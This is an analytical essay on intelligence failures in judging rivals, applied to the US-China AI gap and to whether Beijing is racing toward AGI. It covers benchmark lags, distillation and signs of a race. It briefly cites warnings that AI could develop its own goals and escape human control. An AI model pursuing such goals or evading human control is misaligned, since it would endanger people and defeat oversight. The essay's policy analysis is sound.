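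Langan Riekhof and Lin say that R1 shocked policymakers but not most AI researchers because the two groups rarely talked. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* says that it surprised officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations, but also many leading American AI developers. There had been public signs. Chinese media had profiled DeepSeek in 2023, and the research firm SemiAnalysis had written about its capabilities. Some Pentagon employees had reportedly used its chatbot by the autumn of 2024. One obstacle was that intelligence officers had to pass strict reviews before contacting American companies, because the agencies treated such contact as foreign intelligence collection. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, told The Washington Times (2025) that the agencies had not monitored technological targets well enough. Outsiders don't know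 what the agencies had told officials in secret.

The BJP's manifesto was just as public in 1998, but readers had to judge whether the party meant what it said, and India's long record of restraint gave them a reason to doubt it. V3 came with a technical report, and an official who doubted DeepSeek's claims could have asked an engineer to download the model and run it four weeks before R1 came out. It was harder to know in advance which of China's many AI companies deserved attention.

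Published research had been less help with the Soviet bomb. Two researchers at RAND, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, later traced much of the early Soviet atomic effort in Russian journals that, Time reported, had been "lying almost undisturbed in the Library of Congress". The journals showed that Soviet physicists were good. But open discussion of atomic energy had stopped when the war began, so nobody could have used the journals to predict when the Soviets would have a bomb.

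### Estimates of the gap in late 2026

Analysts usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test tasks, and combine many benchmarks into an index. They often express the gap as the time between an American model first reaching a score and a Chinese model matching it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag on 3 December, using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. DeepSeek's R1 had been 130 days behind when it came out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

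Such lags depend on when people measure them. Kimi was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days simply because 29 days had passed. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points on 3 December but didn't affect the lag, which is counted from the day a closed model first scored 337. The gap in points can therefore widen without changing the lag in days.

Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The average gap on Epoch's own index was eight points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch has also compared countries directly, estimating that Chinese models had lagged the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. In April, Mahmood (2026) cited that estimate to a House committee in *China's Illicit Campaign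 to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*.

The choice of tests matters as much as the choice of models. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a much larger gap on those with private questions. A likely reason is that companies can prepare their models for public tests, either deliberately or by accidentally including the questions in the training data.

| Estimate | Models compared | Period | Lag |
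|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match its score | 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | Average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, cited by Mahmood | Best Chinese and best American models | Average from 2023 to January 2026 | 7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, public tests | After January 2025 | 4–6 months |
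| *How far behind are open models?* | Open-weight and closed models, private tests | After January 2025 | 8–10 months |

Even the trend is uncertain. The comparison of private and public tests found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and grew afterwards. But *How far behind is open-source AI?*, which uses another index from Artificial Analysis, puts the gap at nearly ten months for V3 and about two to three and a half months for more recent models. The estimate for V3 also depends on the tests used. SemiAnalysis averaged four benchmarks from the period and gave V3 a score of 94.1, compared with 95.5 for GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released seven months earlier. By that measure, V3 was about seven months behind.

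Open-weight models are also an imperfect stand-in for Chinese ones, because some of them are American, and some Chinese models are closed. Kimi K3.1 Pro was closed at first. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists it as a proprietary model released in October and ranks it fourth of 215 models in its price range on the firm's Intelligence Index. China had therefore reached that level before the open-weight figures showed it. By 4 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points on that index, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026).

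None of these lags is a forecast. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) rejects the simple view that China will certainly catch up, and says the long-term course depends more on economics than on ability, because companies need revenue to pay for the next models.

### What public scores leave out

Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real lag could be longer or shorter than the gap between releases. Suppose a Chinese company releases its model 64 days after an American one. If the American company finished its model 90 days before releasing it and the Chinese company finished 30 days before, the real lag is 124 days. If the Chinese company waited 90 days and the American one 30, the real lag is only four days. Public benchmarks can't detect an unreleased Chinese model, which is the closest AI equivalent to a nuclear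 device in a shaft at Pokhran.

Distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes scores harder to interpret. Mahmood, who works for the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges with its models to about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. He argued that Chinese developers are consistently a few months behind because they copy American models, and that independent work would be unlikely to produce such a steady lag. But companies that read the same research and see which American methods succeed might also follow at a steady distance. Mahmood conceded that how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI is hard to estimate.

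If Mahmood is right, Chinese progress would slow once American companies found a way to block the copying. That matters for predicting the next model, but how Moonshot or DeepSeek trained the current one doesn't change what it can do. In the 1940s, the CIA's analysts wrongly discounted borrowed knowledge altogether, reasoning that the lack of good ore cancelled out whatever the Soviets had gained from espionage.

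Companies can also deliberately limit what their public models can do. A company that fears misuse might, for example, leave material about cyberattacks out of the training data. Someone who tested only the public model would then underestimate what the company can build.

### Overestimating a rival

Most of the errors described so far made a rival look weaker than it was, but American analysts have often overestimated rivals too. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and American officials began to fear a "missile gap". *Are you really in a race?* recounts this largely from the memoir of Daniel Ellsberg, who worked at RAND at the time. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA expected the Soviets to have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps by 1959. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number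 at four, all at one site, when the United States had about 40. Unlike India, which had hidden its strength, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had exaggerated his country's, boasting of turning out missiles "like sausages".

Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets could have built many more missiles but chose not to. The analysts had therefore misjudged a decision, as their successors did in 1998, but the earlier analysts had expected a hostile government to do everything it could.

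Before the Iraq war, the agencies assumed too much concealment. In a formal estimate in 2002, they judged that Iraq had continued its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. As Langan Riekhof and Lin recount, the agencies knew that Saddam Hussein had used such weapons, had deceived observers before and had obstructed UN inspectors. After the invasion, American forces found no such programmes. Anyone who has learned from Pokhran to distrust a quiet site could make the same mistake. In the earlier worked example, an analyst who starts at 20% and believes that satellites always miss real preparations will still put the chance of a test at about 21% after seeing nothing, because on that assumption an empty picture can't be reassuring.

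Analysts can also overestimate China's AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have historically overestimated Chinese progress. *Are you really in a race?* warns that fear of a Chinese lead in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most cognitive work, could push the United States into a hurried AGI project. If China were not racing, that project would mainly make a dangerous technology arrive sooner, before anyone had made it safe.

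Better information would help prevent both kinds of error. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* proposes that intelligence officers monitor the electricity used by Chinese data centres, the smuggling of chips, and the most important Chinese researchers and organisations. Electricity and chips are inputs, so analysts would have to combine data on them with tests of the models themselves. The CIA's analysts had relied on an input, uranium ore, and had explained away the calcium.

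## Judging what China wants from AI

Tests of models and data on chips help show what Chinese companies can build, but not what China's leaders have decided to build. In 1998 American officials misjudged that kind of decision by India's leaders. The nearest equivalent for China is the disputed question of whether it is racing to build AGI.

People on the two sides of this dispute often use the same words to mean different things. "China" can mean the government in Beijing, the companies that train the models, or scientists at universities and state-backed institutes. "Leading in AI" can mean having the most advanced models or having the most factories, hospitals and offices that use AI.

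### The case that Beijing mainly wants to spread AI

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". He said they want to use AI to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services. He made an exception for some companies, naming DeepSeek and Alibaba. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he describes an industry that competes on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as cars and robots.

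The best evidence for this view is AI Plus, a plan that China's cabinet issued in August 2025. According to American Affairs' *National Orchestration and Provincial Competition*, the plan calls for 70% integration of AI in six key areas by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and doesn't mention competition or the United States. Local officials win promotion by delivering on such priorities. Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, pays a company 1 million yuan for making a model open source and 5 million for products used in manufacturing and heavy industry. VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, adds that officials want AI use that they can monitor and steer at every level of the economy.

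The American Affairs essay blames American misreadings on the country's "worst habit", which is assuming that the Chinese "think and behave just like us".

Spending also fits Chan's account, but it is weak evidence of what anyone in China wants. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. Chinese companies have less money, and export controls keep them from buying the best chips. A company that badly wanted AGI but couldn't buy the chips would also spend less and work hard on efficiency.

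### The case that China is pursuing AGI

In the Five-Year Plan of March 2026, the Chinese government promised to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". Qian notes in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that when Beijing used the Chinese term in 2017, readers could safely take it to mean "general-purpose AI". The new plan treats AGI and general-purpose models as separate things. In April 2025, a professor with his own theory of AGI briefed the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, at a session Xi Jinping chaired. Still, the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested but not yet convinced.

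Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* goes further, finding AGI-linked targets in AI Plus, the plan Chan cites as evidence of other priorities. It argues that Beijing sees advanced research and wide adoption as reinforcing each other. American Affairs, despite its complaint about projection, says the government has not settled on one approach and may be taking superintelligence seriously. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, similarly concludes that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not the "North Star" that it is in Silicon Valley, and might never be.

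The evidence about companies is clearer. The chief executives of Moonshot and Zhipu (Z.ai) have both said that their mission is to reach AGI by making language models larger. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie sees recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that builds AI, as a critical path to AGI.

Some researchers agree. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* (2026) describes "The Last AI Built by Humans", a report by scientists from leading universities and technology companies. According to Qian, many others think AGI will have to learn by acting in the physical world through robots, which would take much longer than improving software.

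People who think China is racing can also point to American intelligence. In its Annual Threat Assessment of March 2026, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (2026), which now leads the Intelligence Community, wrote that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". Gabbard (2026), in *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, presented this to Congress as the agencies' joint judgement. But the assessment's next sentence describes China driving AI adoption at home and abroad, and its passages on AI and China do not mention AGI, so citing it as proof of a race to AGI adds a claim the agencies did not make. According to Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026), the 2025 edition described China as aiming to be the "most influential AI power by 2030". China could achieve that by getting much of the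 world to run on its free models.

### Mirror-imaging in both directions

In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) sets out an argument he often hears: the United States should slow AI down before it escapes human control, but it can't unless China does, and China won't. The last step is a claim about Chinese intentions, and Thompson says many people who rely on it begin by admitting they are not China experts.

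Some officials in Washington are probably reasoning from their own beliefs. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how three ideas spread there after the release of ChatGPT: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate. An official who believes all three will expect Beijing to race, but only by assuming that Beijing believes them too. American companies have a reason to encourage this expectation. The Wire China notes that they have cited the contest with China when asking for new energy infrastructure, less state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

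Mirror-imaging can also lead people to expect restraint, as it did in 1998. Chan told the committee that the United States would have a decisive advantage if everything depended on computing power and the race to AGI. China might enter that race even if it would probably lose. Vajpayee tested despite the sanctions because waiting looked worse, and China's leaders might likewise decide that falling behind in AGI would hurt them more than trying and failing. They might also think they could win. Some of the scientists Qian describes think AGI will be reached through robotics, where China's factories would be an advantage.

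Some writers who think China is avoiding the race also think that is the right choice. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin uses the stag hunt, a game theory problem in which two hunters can catch a stag only together but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter does worst by going after the stag while the other goes after hares. Graylin thinks the United States is doing this by pursuing superintelligence, while China collects the smaller but reliable gains from putting AI to practical use. He may be right about which course is wiser, but that isn't evidence of which one Beijing has chosen.

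Americans can also miss Chinese work on AGI because they expect it to look like their own. Qian gives two examples. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, described a system that fed records of its agents' work back into training and found over 100 new neural network designs in two days. In February 2026 the company MiniMax said AI was writing 80% of its new code. Neither used the term "recursive self-improvement", although by most technical readings both were attempting it. Qian doesn't think they were hiding anything, since automating research is useful whatever one believes about AGI. But an analyst who judged China's ambitions by counting mentions of AGI would overlook both, much as analysts in 1998 searched Pokhran for the test preparations they knew from other countries.

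### Public plans and private assurances

The BJP's 1998 manifesto was a better guide to its plans than the assurances its leaders gave to American visitors. The party wrote the manifesto for its own voters, whereas Vajpayee was talking to foreigners who might have tried to stop him. It is more useful to ask whom a speaker is addressing, and what the speaker would lose by misleading them, than whether a statement is public. Khrushchev's public boasts about Soviet missiles, for example, were false.

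The Five-Year Plan and AI Plus most resemble the manifesto. Beijing writes such plans for its own officials and companies, so misleading them would hurt Beijing. If it secretly cared only about AGI, it would be sending thousands of local officials to work on the wrong thing. The plans are also as vague as the manifesto, since Beijing promises to "explore" AGI without committing to build it.

Company leaders who talk about AGI are addressing investors and possible recruits, who like ambition. Z.ai's chief executive described his route to AGI in an interview shortly before the company sold shares to the public. He may well have meant what he said, but he wasn't speaking for the government.

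Chinese leaders' statements to Americans about restraint are the nearest equivalent to the Indian assurances. Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026 and said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail. Even a sincere promise of restraint would prove little if the diplomat who made it did not know about a secret project.

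A few days earlier the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, had warned that AI could develop its own goals in an "intelligence explosion" and threaten human survival. The Party's own members read *Qiushi*, so the warning is harder to dismiss as an attempt to please foreigners. But *Qiushi* did not call for slowing AI development, and some readers may take the warning as only the journal's view.

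### Signs of a decision to race

Actions are better evidence when the government has to give something up to take them. The most informative so far is Beijing's response when Washington relaxed export controls on the H200, an advanced AI chip made by the American company Nvidia. Beijing restricted imports of the chip to protect its own chipmakers. Chinese companies needed official approval to buy it, and Graylin cites remarks by Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, suggesting that none had been sold by the time Graylin wrote.

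Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst sees a 50% chance that China is racing to AGI. A government in such a race might turn such chips away 10% of the time, while one that cared more about its own chip industry might do so 60% of the time. After seeing the restrictions, the analyst should lower the chance of a race to about 14%.

China's drive to make its own chips, which Chan compares to the Manhattan Project, is much less informative, because Beijing has good reasons for it whether or not it is racing. If a racing government would start such a programme 90% of the time and any other government 80%, the analyst's estimate that China is racing should rise only from 50% to 53%.

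The H200 restrictions are also evidence only against the view that China is racing to build AGI soon. A government that expected AGI to take 15 years might refuse foreign chips to build up a supply that Washington couldn't cut off.

CNAS recommends that the United States develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds. Such tracking would mainly show how close China was getting to AGI. A decision to race would more likely show in how Beijing allocated its resources.

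**Chip allocation.** Chinese cities now give out vouchers that help many small companies rent computing power. If Beijing decided to race, it would probably move chips from these schemes and from commercial services to one or two laboratories. That would be a strong sign of a race, because it would slow the AI adoption that officials have promised.

**Very large computing sites.** A June 2025 report, cited in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *AGI Race*, counted more than 250 state-backed AI data centres in China. Their size matters more than their number, because many scattered centres are better suited to serving users than to training one enormous model. Chan notes that American sites are reaching a gigawatt and hold hundreds of thousands of chips. A state-run site on that scale would be far harder to hide than a nuclear test shaft in the desert, but a satellite could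 not show what the chips were doing.

**A halt in publication.** Most leading Chinese companies release their models openly with detailed technical reports, so outsiders would notice if several stopped at once. In July 2026 officials were discussing limits on foreign access to the best models. China Economic Review's *Beijing weighing up curbing overseas access to top Chinese AI models* (2026) says the talks covered unreleased models too. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) links the talks to national security and to worries about American models such as Anthropic's Mythos, known for its cybersecurity skills. Companies might also stop publishing to earn more, which Graylin says Alibaba is debating.

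**State control of laboratories.** InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, reports that Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI specialists since the start of the year and now requires some of their spouses and children to get permission too. Beijing also made the American company Meta undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a Chinese AI firm. But a government that only wanted to keep a valuable industry at home might do the same. It would mean more if Beijing merged the staff and computers of rival companies, because Graylin describes them as competing far more than they cooperate.

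By late 2026, the public evidence pointed to a government that was tightening its hold on AI but had probably not ordered a race to AGI. It might never need to order one, because Chinese companies are already pursuing AGI for their own reasons, whereas India could not have tested without Vajpayee's order. Graylin thinks that neither government knew much about DeepSeek's innovations before January 2025. Analysts who waited for a decision in Beijing could therefore miss a company's breakthrough. They might also fail to recognise AGI when it came, since CNAS warns that its arrival might be neither sudden nor observable, unlike a nuclear explosion, which registers on seismographs.

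### Playing the rival

Langan Riekhof and Lin, like Jeremiah, want contrarians. They would give policymakers a permanent devil's advocate so that someone plans for events that seem unlikely. They also propose that scientists and engineers play a rival and work out what they would do under its constraints.

This could work well for technical problems. American engineers told to build a strong model with only the chips DeepSeek could get might have found some of the same efficiency gains. Playing the Politburo is harder. Americans playing India's cabinet in April 1998 could still have decided to wait, because they did not know how little time Indian leaders thought they had left. A contrarian in the group might have argued for testing, but would have known no more about India than the others.

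Langan Riekhof and Lin therefore want the players to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the rival's culture and intentions. They warn that players without a detailed understanding of how the other side thinks "play other actors like themselves", and the exercise fails.
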